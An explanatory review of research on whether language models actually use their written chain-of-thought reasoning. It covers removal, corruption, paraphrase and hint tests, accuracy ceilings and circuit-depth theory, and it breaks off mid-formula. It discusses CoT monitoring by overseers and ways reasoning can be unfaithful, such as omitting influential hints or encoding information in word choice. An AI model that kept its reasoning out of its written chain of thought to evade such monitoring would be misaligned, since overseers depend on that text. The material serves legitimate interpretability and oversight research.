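# Testing whether language models use their written reasoning: choosing problems hard enough to need it

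## How do researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model may first write that it needs the third side, then use Pythagoras' theorem to work out that this side is 13 cm, and then add the three sides to get 30 cm. The paper notes that a model may write such steps because the prompt tells it to think step by step, or because its training encouraged it to.

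The steps often make the answer more accurate, and people can read them. Readability matters to AI safety researchers because an overseer can search the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. This search is of little use if the text is unrelated to what the model does next.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, in what is called a forward pass, and gets a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds a token to the text and starts another pass. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, which limits how many computations the model can do in sequence within one pass. A chain of thought (CoT) gets around this limit because the model can write an intermediate result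 into the text and use it in later passes.

Researchers can also have the same model answer immediately, without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with a prompt that included the instruction "Immediately output ONLY your integer answer, and nothing else." A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question takes one forward pass, while a long number may take several.

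### Why nobody can check faithfulness directly

Written reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model wrongly calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 cm without mentioning the change. The text reads smoothly, but a reader who followed it literally would get a different perimeter.

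To check faithfulness directly, a researcher would have to compare the CoT with a description of what the model actually did, and nobody has that description. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their study. Human judges cannot solve the problem either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that a yes-or-no verdict was useful, because any explanation leaves something out and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They proposed instead to ask how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or type of input.

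Researchers can run a perturbation test, in which they change something and see whether the answer changes. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that these studies establish whether the answer depends on anything besides the chain of thought (CoT), which is an easier question than whether the CoT describes the model's actual reasoning, and only loosely related to it.

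### Four ways to alter the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, devised four procedures that later work still draws on. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and eight multiple-choice tests, from primary-school science to algebra. For each question they collected 100 CoTs and split them into sentences, with an average of four per CoT. After each CoT they added a fixed prompt asking for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

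In one of the algebra questions, 30% of an invented population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find what percentage of the whole population has at least four. The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. The table summarizes the model's original CoT and the CoT after the researchers added a mistake.

| Sentence | Original CoT | CoT with a mistake |
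|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% own at least one television | The same |
| 2 | 24% of those owners have at least four | 20% of those owners have at least four |
| 3 | 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2% | 20% of 30% is 6% |
| 4 | The answer is D (7.2%) | The answer is C (4.67%) |

In early answering, researchers give the model none of the original CoT, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and ask for the answer each time. They want to rule out post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when its conclusion is already settled. In the television question, sentences 1 and 2 only restate the problem, so a model that answers D after two sentences has therefore done the multiplication without writing it down. If it reaches D only after sentence 3, the written multiplication made the difference. Even then, the inference is limited. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning can be both post-hoc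 and faithful, or neither, and that ruling out post-hoc reasoning only leaves fewer ways for the CoT to mislead.

They condense the outcome into a score, the area over the curve (AOC). Put the fraction of the CoT that the model receives on the horizontal axis, and on the vertical axis the share of answers that match the answer after the complete CoT. If the model changes its answer until late in the CoT, the curve stays low for most of its length and leaves a large area above it. If the answer never changes, the curve runs along the top and the area is zero. The paper describes the score in words. To put it in symbols, take the CoTs that are *n* sentences long and let $m_n(k)$ be the share of answers that match after the first *k* sentences. With straight lines between the measured points, the area for that length is

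$$A_n = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_n(k-1)+m_n(k)}{2}$$

and the score for the whole test is

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n A_n$$

where $w_n$ is the fraction of all CoTs that have *n* sentences. To take invented figures, suppose that 40% of answers match after zero, one or two sentences of a four-sentence CoT, and that all of them match after three. The area is then 1 − (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 1)/4, or 0.375. The score cannot reach 1, because the complete CoT always matches itself, and a model that guesses among five options will sometimes hit the same letter by luck.

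Adding mistakes is a second check on post-hoc reasoning. Another language model rewrites one sentence of the CoT to contain an error, such as the 20% in the table. The researchers delete everything after that sentence and let the original model write the rest, as it did with sentences 3 and 4 of the corrupted version. If the final answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring its CoT. The score is the same area, but with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis.

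The procedure is noisier than early answering. The researchers estimate that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% may not have. The model also regenerates the rest of the CoT with some randomness, so a few answers would change even without a mistake.

In the television question, the corrupted reasoning arrives at 6%, which is not among the options, and the model answers 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the closest option, but option D, 7.2%, is closer (1.2 points away, against 1.33). If the model had picked the closest option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the error to 6%. On multiple-choice questions, an unchanged answer does not always mean that the mistake had no effect.

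Paraphrasing tests whether the CoT helps the model through information hidden in its choice of words or punctuation, which a human reader would miss, rather than through what it appears to say. A language model rewords the beginning of the CoT, and the original model continues from the new wording. The rewording model does not see the question, so it cannot add help of its own. A paraphrase of the television CoT would keep the 30% and the 24% and change the words around them. The researchers reword only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer outright. If the benefit of the CoT came from a hidden code, accuracy should be lower with the rewording than without it.

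The filler-token procedure replaces the whole CoT with dots. A longer text gives the network more positions at which to compute, whatever the text says, and the model might use that extra computation for reasoning it never writes down. Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy with strings of dots ranging from zero tokens to the length of the longest CoT they had collected for the question, in steps of five tokens. If dots improved accuracy as much as the CoT did, the content of the CoT would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

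Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the dots differently. They replace the CoT with a single "..." and count the CoT as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This version is a removal test, as is early answering. Removal tests delete, truncate or blank out the CoT. Adding mistakes is a corruption test, which puts an error into the CoT and lets the model continue from there.

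Lanham and colleagues did not present any of the four tests as proof that the CoT is faithful. Each test can at most rule out one way for it to be unfaithful, and they say they cannot tell whether they have listed every way. Their results varied widely by task.

### Changing the prompt instead

A hint test adds a hint to the prompt and leaves the CoT unedited. In the usual form, described by Zaman and Srivastava, the model first answers the question normally. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and put a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor favours it. In the television question, where the model chose D, the professor might favour B. The model then writes a new CoT and a new answer. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and count the new CoT as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful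 otherwise.

A second language model usually checks the CoT, since a search for the word "professor" would also count a CoT that mentions the professor only at the end, to compare answers. This judge can be wrong; the one Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own reading 80% of the time. Other hints are less conspicuous. For example, METR replicated earlier tests that put the answer in a block of made-up metadata or in what looks like the code that will grade the question.

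The method gives researchers some ground truth. They don't know everything that went into the model's answer, but if adding the hint changed the answer, they know the hint was one influence. Researchers disagree about what it proves when the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought (CoT) is always a compressed account, and that one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

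### From computation to text, and from text to answer

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that are often conflated. Contextual faithfulness links the CoT to the answer, and it holds if changing the text changes the answer. Parametric faithfulness links the model's internal computation to the CoT, and it holds if the text corresponds to what happens inside the model. It is called parametric because what the model has learned is stored in its parameters.

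Removal and corruption tests measure the link from the CoT to the answer. Because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, they cannot establish the link from the computation to the CoT. If a researcher deletes the sentence with the 7.2%, the model may still be able to multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally, so an unchanged answer of D is no evidence of whether the deleted sentence described that multiplication correctly. If the answer does change, the cause may be that the model read "20%" in its own CoT and used that figure, even though it would otherwise have used 24%. This shows that the text can affect the answer, but not that the original text was an accurate account of the computation. The hint test does provide evidence about the link from the computation to the CoT, but only for the single influence the researchers planted.

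Tutek and colleagues tried to test that link by altering the model. They take one sentence of the CoT and train a copy of the model until the sentence becomes less probable, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original on other text. Then they ask both versions to answer without a CoT. If the answers differ, the model was probably relying internally on what the sentence expresses, and one such sentence is enough for the CoT to count as faithful. To check that the training has not damaged the model more broadly, they test whether the copy still gives the same answers to 20 other questions from the same test. They treat the share of CoTs that count as faithful as a lower bound, because a model with several ways to reach an answer can lose one and still reach it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026)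 uses the same procedure.

Zaman and Srivastava note that this method works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its CoT. It can therefore examine the model's internals only on questions where the model could reach its answer without writing anything.

The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* suggests that in such cases, when the question is easy, the model may do its reasoning in one forward pass, and both the CoT and the answer may follow from that reasoning. Researchers tend to picture the question leading to the CoT and the CoT leading to the answer. If the reasoning instead happens in one forward pass, the CoT would be an accurate transcript with no influence on the answer, and a removal test would count it as unfaithful.

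A model uses its CoT if the content of the CoT affects the answer, and needs it if it could not reliably give that answer without it. Suppose that a model answers D to the television question with all of its CoT, half of it or none. Its answers may never depend on its CoT, however hard the problem. Or they may depend on it whenever a problem is too hard to solve at once, and 24% of 30% was easy enough. The test gives the same result in both cases, so an unchanged answer does not show whether the model never uses its CoT or just did not need it for this problem.

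## Why can't easy problems separate unused reasoning from unnecessary reasoning?

Testing more easy problems does not help distinguish a model that never uses its CoT from one that uses it only when necessary. Both models would give the same answers with and without their CoTs, even on a thousand questions as easy as the television question. Their results would differ only on problems too hard to solve without written reasoning.

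### Combining removal with corruption

A removal test measures whether the model can solve the problem without its CoT, and a corruption test measures whether the content of the CoT affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) make the same distinction between needing a CoT and being constrained by it in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

Researchers can run both tests on the same problems, which gives four possible combinations of results. Removing the CoT hurts if the model often fails to answer correctly without it. An inserted error propagates if the model follows it to a wrong answer.

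| | The inserted error propagates | The inserted error does not propagate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal hurts | The model needs its CoT on these problems, and the content of the CoT affects the answer | The model needs to write something, but it may have repaired the error, or the extra tokens may help whatever they contain |
| Removal does not hurt | The model uses its CoT, although it could manage without it | The model did not need its CoT, and nobody can tell whether it would use one on a harder problem |

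The strongest evidence that a model uses its chain of thought (CoT) comes from problems where removing the CoT lowers accuracy and errors in it carry through to the answer. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as separate properties, and notes that even a necessary CoT can omit information from the prompt that mattered.

A model can also follow an error in a CoT it didn't need. If it would have answered D to the television question without a CoT, but answers C when its CoT is corrupted, the original, correct CoT may still have contributed nothing.

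On easy problems, researchers should often expect neither test to have much effect. For example, Jia and Mu tested corruption by inserting errors into the CoTs of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. In 94.5% of cases, the model bypassed the error, meaning that it reached its original answer without adopting or mentioning the error. That figure does not show whether the model needed its CoT, because a model can also bypass an error in a CoT that it needs.

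### When the model needs its CoT but an error in it has no effect

A model could depend on its CoT and still be unaffected by an error in it. If the CoT is removed, the model has to answer at once, but if an error is inserted, the model writes the rest of the CoT and can redo the damaged step. In the television question, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the second sentence of the CoT, but the question still contained the 24%. A model that could not do the multiplication without writing it down could still write 0.24 × 0.3 in the next sentence and answer D.

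Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, measured how much such repairs depend on where the error is. They took correct CoTs that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for four sets of maths word problems, changed a number by at most 3, deleted everything after it, and had GPT-4 continue.

A copying error changes a number that appeared correctly in the question or earlier in the CoT. GPT-4 reached the correct answer in 95% to 99% of these cases, depending on the problem set. A calculation error changes a number when the CoT first derives it, so the model has no correct value to copy. GPT-4 reached the correct answer in 74% to 79% of these cases. When the researchers put the same wrong result in two places, the rate fell to between 26% and 54%. The altered percentage in the television question is a copying error, the kind that GPT-4 repaired most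 often.

Obvious errors are also easier to correct. GPT-4 recovered in 73% to 79% of cases when the number was too high by 1, and in 94% to 100% when it was too high by 101. An absurd error that doesn't affect a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores its CoT.

In some recoveries, the model visibly corrected the error, either by remarking on it (self-correction) or by writing the correct value or calculation without comment. For copying errors, between 27% and 37% of all responses reached the correct answer without clearly correcting the error. GPT-4 had presumably restored the value internally, which suggests that it did not need to write that step correctly, although it may still have needed the rest of the CoT.

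A model can even repair an error and propagate it in the same answer. In one problem, Carmen has 100 dollars, Samantha has 25 dollars more than Carmen, and Daisy has 50 dollars more than Samantha. The researchers twice changed Samantha's amount from 125 to 123 dollars. The model carried the error into Daisy's amount, which became 173 dollars, but used the correct 125 dollars for Samantha in the final sum, so it answered 398 instead of 400. Someone who checked only the final answer would conclude that the model had failed to repair the error.

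Yee and colleagues did not test which problems GPT-4 could solve without the CoTs, so their results don't show how often a model repairs an error in a CoT that it needs. The results do make repair a plausible explanation when removing a CoT lowers accuracy but corrupting it has no effect.

Another possibility is that the model benefits from the number of tokens and not from their content. A corrupted CoT still gives the model extra positions at which to compute, while removing the CoT eliminates them. The filler-token procedure checks this by replacing the CoT with dots. Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not increase accuracy on any of their eight tests and slightly reduced it on two, perhaps because the model had not seen such long rows of dots in training. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly,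 but warns against extrapolating from these models to larger ones.

Even this result depends on difficulty. On seven of the eight tests, the complete CoT raised accuracy by less than five percentage points or lowered it, so there was little benefit for the dots to reproduce. On the eighth, the algebra test, the CoT added 15 points and the dots added none, which is good evidence that the content of the CoT mattered there.

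If removing the CoT hurts performance but corrupting it has no effect, a researcher can run two more checks. The first replaces the CoT with dots of the same length. The second puts the error in a derived value, preferably in more than one place, so that the model cannot copy the correct number from the question. If the dots don't help and the repeated error carries through to the answer, the model probably needs the content of its CoT and had corrected the original error.

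### An easy science test and a hard algebra test

Lanham and colleagues chose eight tests on which they expected written reasoning to help. Accuracy rose on seven, but only AQuA, the algebra test, gained more than five points. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets, similarly found that written reasoning gave large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, models were almost as accurate without written reasoning unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

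The greatest contrast is between AQuA and ARC Easy, a test of primary-school science. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without a CoT. On AQuA, its accuracy rose from 28% without a CoT to 43% with one. The early-answering score, which is higher when cutting the CoT short changes more answers, was 0.02 on ARC Easy and 0.44 on AQuA. On ARC Easy, the CoT changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

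The model was so accurate on ARC Easy that removing its CoT could hardly have changed its answers, so the results don't show that it uses its CoT in algebra but ignores it in science. Out of 100 questions, it gets about four wrong without a CoT and about four wrong with one. Its answer can change only on a question it gets wrong in at least one condition, because two correct answers to the same question are the same answer, so at most about eight answers can change.

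Lanham and colleagues do not give this limit, but it follows from their accuracies by simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the no-CoT accuracy, which is the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer at once, and let *b* be its accuracy with a CoT. The model must be right in both conditions on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. The share of answers that removal changes, *c*, therefore satisfies

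$$c \le 1-(a+b-1) = 2-a-b$$

On ARC Easy, at most 2 − 0.96 − 0.96, or 8%, of answers can change. On AQuA the formula gives 129%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit.

The early-answering score has a similar ceiling, because it also counts changed answers. Suppose a CoT has four sentences and cutting it short never reduces accuracy below 96%. Even if every answer that could change did so at every cut, the score on ARC Easy would be only 0.07. The reported scores were 0.02 on ARC Easy and 0.44 on AQuA, but no model with these accuracies could have scored anywhere near 0.44 on ARC Easy.

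The table gives the results of Lanham and colleagues for all eight tests. The last column is calculated from their rounded accuracies.

| Test | No-CoT accuracy | Accuracy with CoT | Early-answering score | Adding-mistakes score | Most answers that removal can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 | No limit |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 | No limit |
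| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 78% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 63% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 61% |
| OpenBookQA (primary-school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 34% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 22% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 8% |

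The early-answering scores rank in almost the same order as the limits, so researchers need to account for accuracy before interpreting a difference between two of these scores as a difference in faithfulness. The similar order does not prove that the limits cause the scores, since the model may also depend more on its CoT when its no-CoT accuracy is low.

The limit does not apply to corruption, because an inserted error can lead the model to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly without written reasoning. This may partly explain why the adding-mistakes score is higher on every test, though some of the difference is probably noise.

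These figures describe one model from 2023. A model that could solve nearly all of AQuA without a CoT would have as little room to change its answers there as this one had on ARC Easy.

### Why LogiQA complicates the story

The reasoning gain is accuracy with a chain of thought (CoT) minus accuracy without one. Tests with larger gains did not always have higher early-answering scores, as we would expect if removing the CoT changed answers only where the model needed it to answer correctly. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination, had a gain of only one point but the second-highest early-answering score, 0.26, behind AQuA. On HellaSwag, the CoT reduced accuracy by almost five points, yet the early-answering score was higher than on four tests where the CoT helped.

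Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose that, on 100 questions, a CoT turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and 19 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by only one point, although at least 39 answers have changed. The model may also have switched from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) reports a similar pattern for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. It got 44% of its LogiQA questions right without a CoT and 42% with one, but 42% of its answers changed.

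Lanham and colleagues infer from such results that a CoT may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance. A model can indeed follow a bad argument to a wrong answer, and the argument can still accurately describe how it got there. But an unsure model may also switch options after almost any change in the text before its answer, and the early-answering score does not distinguish between these explanations. One way to distinguish them would be to check how often the answer differs between two CoTs that the model writes for the same question.

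LogiQA therefore shows that low accuracy without CoT is not enough. Low accuracy leaves room for the answers to change, but to show that the model needs its CoT to be right, researchers also need problems that it gets right with the CoT. At least some AQuA questions had both properties.

Lanham and colleagues considered two reasons why AQuA and LogiQA had the highest scores. The model may have relied more on its chain of thought because it did poorly on these tests without one, or the connection between reasoning and answer may be clearer in tests that involve logical reasoning. They thought the second explanation less likely after testing models of different sizes, because scores on the same test changed with the model.

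### Larger models and longer sums

For this comparison, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute than the full area scores. They counted how often a model gave the same answer with its complete CoT and with none, which is equivalent to early answering before the first sentence. This measure ranked the tests in much the same order as the full scores.

On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it did so more often than models of any other size. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they were not capable enough to use one. They concluded that only models within a certain range of capability seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

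How much a model needs its CoT can explain the same pattern without assuming anything about faithfulness. A weak model may write a CoT that does not help it, and a strong model may already have the answer before it writes one. Some models in between can solve a problem only if they write out their reasoning.

School science and algebra differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also used addition, where they could vary the difficulty without changing the type of problem. Each sum had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. For example, 264 + 964 is easy, and adding eight two-digit numbers, which the model does in pairs, is harder. The model had to write the total instead of choosing an option. The answer stayed the same more often on easier sums when model size was fixed, and in larger models when the type of sum was fixed.

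This is good evidence that difficulty affects how often a model needs to write, but much weaker evidence about faithfulness. If a model gets a long sum wrong without a CoT, it is unlikely to produce the same wrong total with one. The share of unchanged answers is therefore close to the share of sums that the model gets right both times, which cannot exceed its no-CoT accuracy. When the sums get longer and no-CoT accuracy falls, the share of unchanged answers has to fall too.

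### Does the measure only capture accuracy?

Bentham and colleagues, at the University of Utah, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. Llama 2 came in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The others were Pythia DPO, with at most 2.8 billion, and FLAN-T5, to which they added a related model with 20 billion. They wrote the measure as a formula, where *M* is the model, *D* is the set of questions and the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise:

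$$U(M,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,x)=\mathrm{CoT}(M,x)\right]$$

They call *U* unfaithfulness, following the interpretation of Lanham and colleagues, but the formula contains only the share of unchanged answers.

Some weak models got a very high *U* because they tended to pick the same letter regardless of the question. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without a CoT on every ARC Easy question tested, although it got only 23% right. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A in the original order, it scored 100% without a CoT.

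To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without a CoT, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before:

$$N(M,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,x)=\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,\tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its options shuffled. The corrected measure, *U* divided by *N*, distinguishes a model that keeps choosing the same letter from one that keeps choosing the same answer. If a model always chooses A, *U* and *N* are both 1, so the corrected value is 1. If a model always chooses the correct option, whatever its letter, *U* is again 1. But with four options, the correct one lands on its old letter only a quarter of the time, so *N* is 0.25 and the corrected value is 4.

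After the correction, the measure rose with accuracy. A straight-line relationship with accuracy explained about three quarters of the variation in the measure (R² = 0.74), compared with almost none before the correction (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues argue that a more accurate model does not automatically have less faithful CoTs, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness.

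Part of this correlation comes from the correction itself. A more capable model follows the right option to its new letter more often, which makes *N* smaller and the corrected value larger. But Bentham and colleagues also ran a test without dividing by *N*, in which the options were in a different order with the CoT than without it. The R² was even higher, at 0.862. They point out that this method changes two things at once, but the link with accuracy does not depend on the division.

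The ceiling on changed answers helps explain the link, as their results for Llama 2 on ARC Easy show. The last column is again 2 − *a* − *b*, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Parameters | No-CoT accuracy | Accuracy with CoT | Answers that changed | Most that could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75% | 73% | 24% | 52% |
| 13 billion | 84% | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 92% | 8% | 16% |

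Each model changed roughly half of the answers that it could have changed. The largest model changed its answer a third as often as the smallest, which would make it look much less faithful, but the share of answers it could have changed was also less than a third of the smallest model's.

Bentham and colleagues found that once models were capable enough, larger ones changed their answers less often. This decline began at 13 billion parameters in the original study, but at about 1 billion for Pythia DPO and apparently below 7 billion for Llama 2 in theirs. The FLAN-T5 results are hard to interpret because their paper lists identical figures for three model sizes on ARC Easy, which suggests an error in the data.

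They also tested whether the most faithful model size depends on difficulty, and found that it does not. If it did, the most faithful size should have been smaller for two-digit addition than for three-digit addition, but by this measure the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the most faithful on both. However, they compared only three sizes, and acknowledge that this may be too few to see a difference. If the most faithful size were 10 billion parameters for two-digit sums and 20 billion for three-digit sums, the 13-billion-parameter model could still be the most faithful of the three on both. The result also doesn't show whether a given model depends more on its CoT when the sums get harder.

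The criticism undermines any faithfulness ranking of models or tests that is based only on unchanged answers. It also undermines the claim that larger models reason less faithfully, and the interpretation of ARC Easy's 0.02 as evidence that the model ignores its CoT. Lanham and colleagues chose the simpler measure because it predicted the early-answering score so well, so that score is open to the same objection.

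But the share of unchanged answers is still a useful measure of need. If a model reliably gives the same correct answer without its CoT, it did not need the CoT for that question, however accurate it is on others. The criticism also leaves the corruption results largely intact, since Bentham and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. And it fits Lanham and colleagues' own explanation for their results on model size, that a capable model may be able to predict the answer confidently without a CoT.

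Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the information in the CoT's steps in their parameters and use it without writing it down. If so, the CoT could accurately describe the model's reasoning even where removing it doesn't change the answer. They proposed testing this by altering the parameters that hold a step, an idea close to the unlearning method that Tutek and colleagues later used. Correcting the removal score for task accuracy or for the model's preference for certain answer letters would not show whether the CoT is accurate, because almost none of the model's answers on ARC Easy depended on writing anything first.

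## What kinds of problem force a model to write out its steps?

A model may fail at a problem because it lacks knowledge that writing out steps can't supply, such as the year a certain bridge opened. Other problems are parallel, meaning they contain many small steps that don't depend on each other. To count the seven-letter words in a book, for example, ten people could each take a few chapters and add up their counts at the end. In a serial problem, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra people help much less. Someone following a ball under five shuffled cups has to watch the shuffles in order, because each one starts from where the last one left the ball.

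Researchers have a principled reason to expect that a model must write out its steps only when the problem is serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before. Without writing, a language model can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. A model may also need to write out its steps for a parallel problem, but a better-trained model might solve the same problem without doing so.

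### Why written tokens allow more steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer processes all the tokens at once. Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down, so a result from a later layer can return to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token.

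Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute something like AND or OR. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, its circuit has the same depth however long the input is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length and some gates can take a majority vote. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division, sorting and the addition of many numbers as members of this class.

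Earlier proofs showed that a transformer without a CoT can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a CoT adds, depending on how its length grows with the input, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Growth of the CoT with input length *n* | Example for 1,000 input tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
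| Logarithmic | 10 tokens | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| Linear | 1,000 tokens | Also any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 tokens, if the CoT grows with *n*² | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a CoT of *T* steps is enough for a transformer to carry out any circuit with *T* gates, however deep the circuit is. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier values, combines them and writes the result. The next pass can read that result at its first layer, so the model never has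 to compute more than one gate per pass.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks. CoTs give a model more correct intermediate results to learn from than answers alone, which might by itself explain an advantage. For a fairer comparison, they trained other models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. On sequences of permutations of five objects, accuracy without a CoT was still mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. On addition with remainders, a parallel problem, shallow models trained this way did well at moderate lengths.

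The proofs rest on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. For their positive results, they also assume slightly unusual layers and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as in real models, but allow a different transformer for each input length. Both show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. The claim that no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles without a CoT assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

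### Why a small serial problem may not need a CoT

All of these results concern problems whose size grows without limit. He and colleagues point out that at any fixed size, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table, so the theorems don't prove that a model needs a CoT for eight shuffles.

He and colleagues measured how many permutations small transformers can combine in sequence without a CoT. The permutations came from A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained the models without a CoT, but with the correct running result as a target at every position. A model with two layers could follow about 8 permutations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Even the two-layer model must have done more than one step per layer. A model can therefore solve an eight-permutation problem in one forward pass,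 at least if it has trained on little else.

A model can also need a CoT for a problem that could in theory be solved in parallel. He and colleagues trained small transformers on another group of 60 operations, called A₄ × Z₅. A circuit of fixed depth can solve this task perfectly, but without a CoT the models did not learn that circuit, so they reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128 operations.

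Their test of ready-made models has the same complication. He and colleagues described an object with 60 possible orientations to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, listed a few rotations, and asked for the final orientation. With its full CoT, the largest model was right 62% of the time on four rotations. Without a CoT, no model exceeded 3%, and guessing would give 1.7%. They present this as an example of their theory, but the models did just as badly without a CoT on two parallel versions of the task. Limited depth can't explain the failure at four steps, because it also occurs on the parallel versions. The prompt's format may explain it, since the prompt spells out what each rotation does to all 60 orientations.

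The theory is more useful for predicting what happens as models improve. Better training might let a model solve a parallel problem of any length without a CoT. But if the conjecture holds, researchers can always make a five-cup problem too long for a forward pass of a given depth to solve.

### How much can a model do between readable tokens?

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind quantify the opaque serial depth of real models. This is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a token of the CoT. They break the model into elementary operations with at most two inputs each. Multiplying two numbers adds one operation to the chain. Adding four numbers adds two, because the model can add both pairs at the same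 time and then add the results. In general, adding *n* numbers adds log₂ *n* operations to the chain, rounded up.

For the smallest model they examined in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, the depth is at most

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

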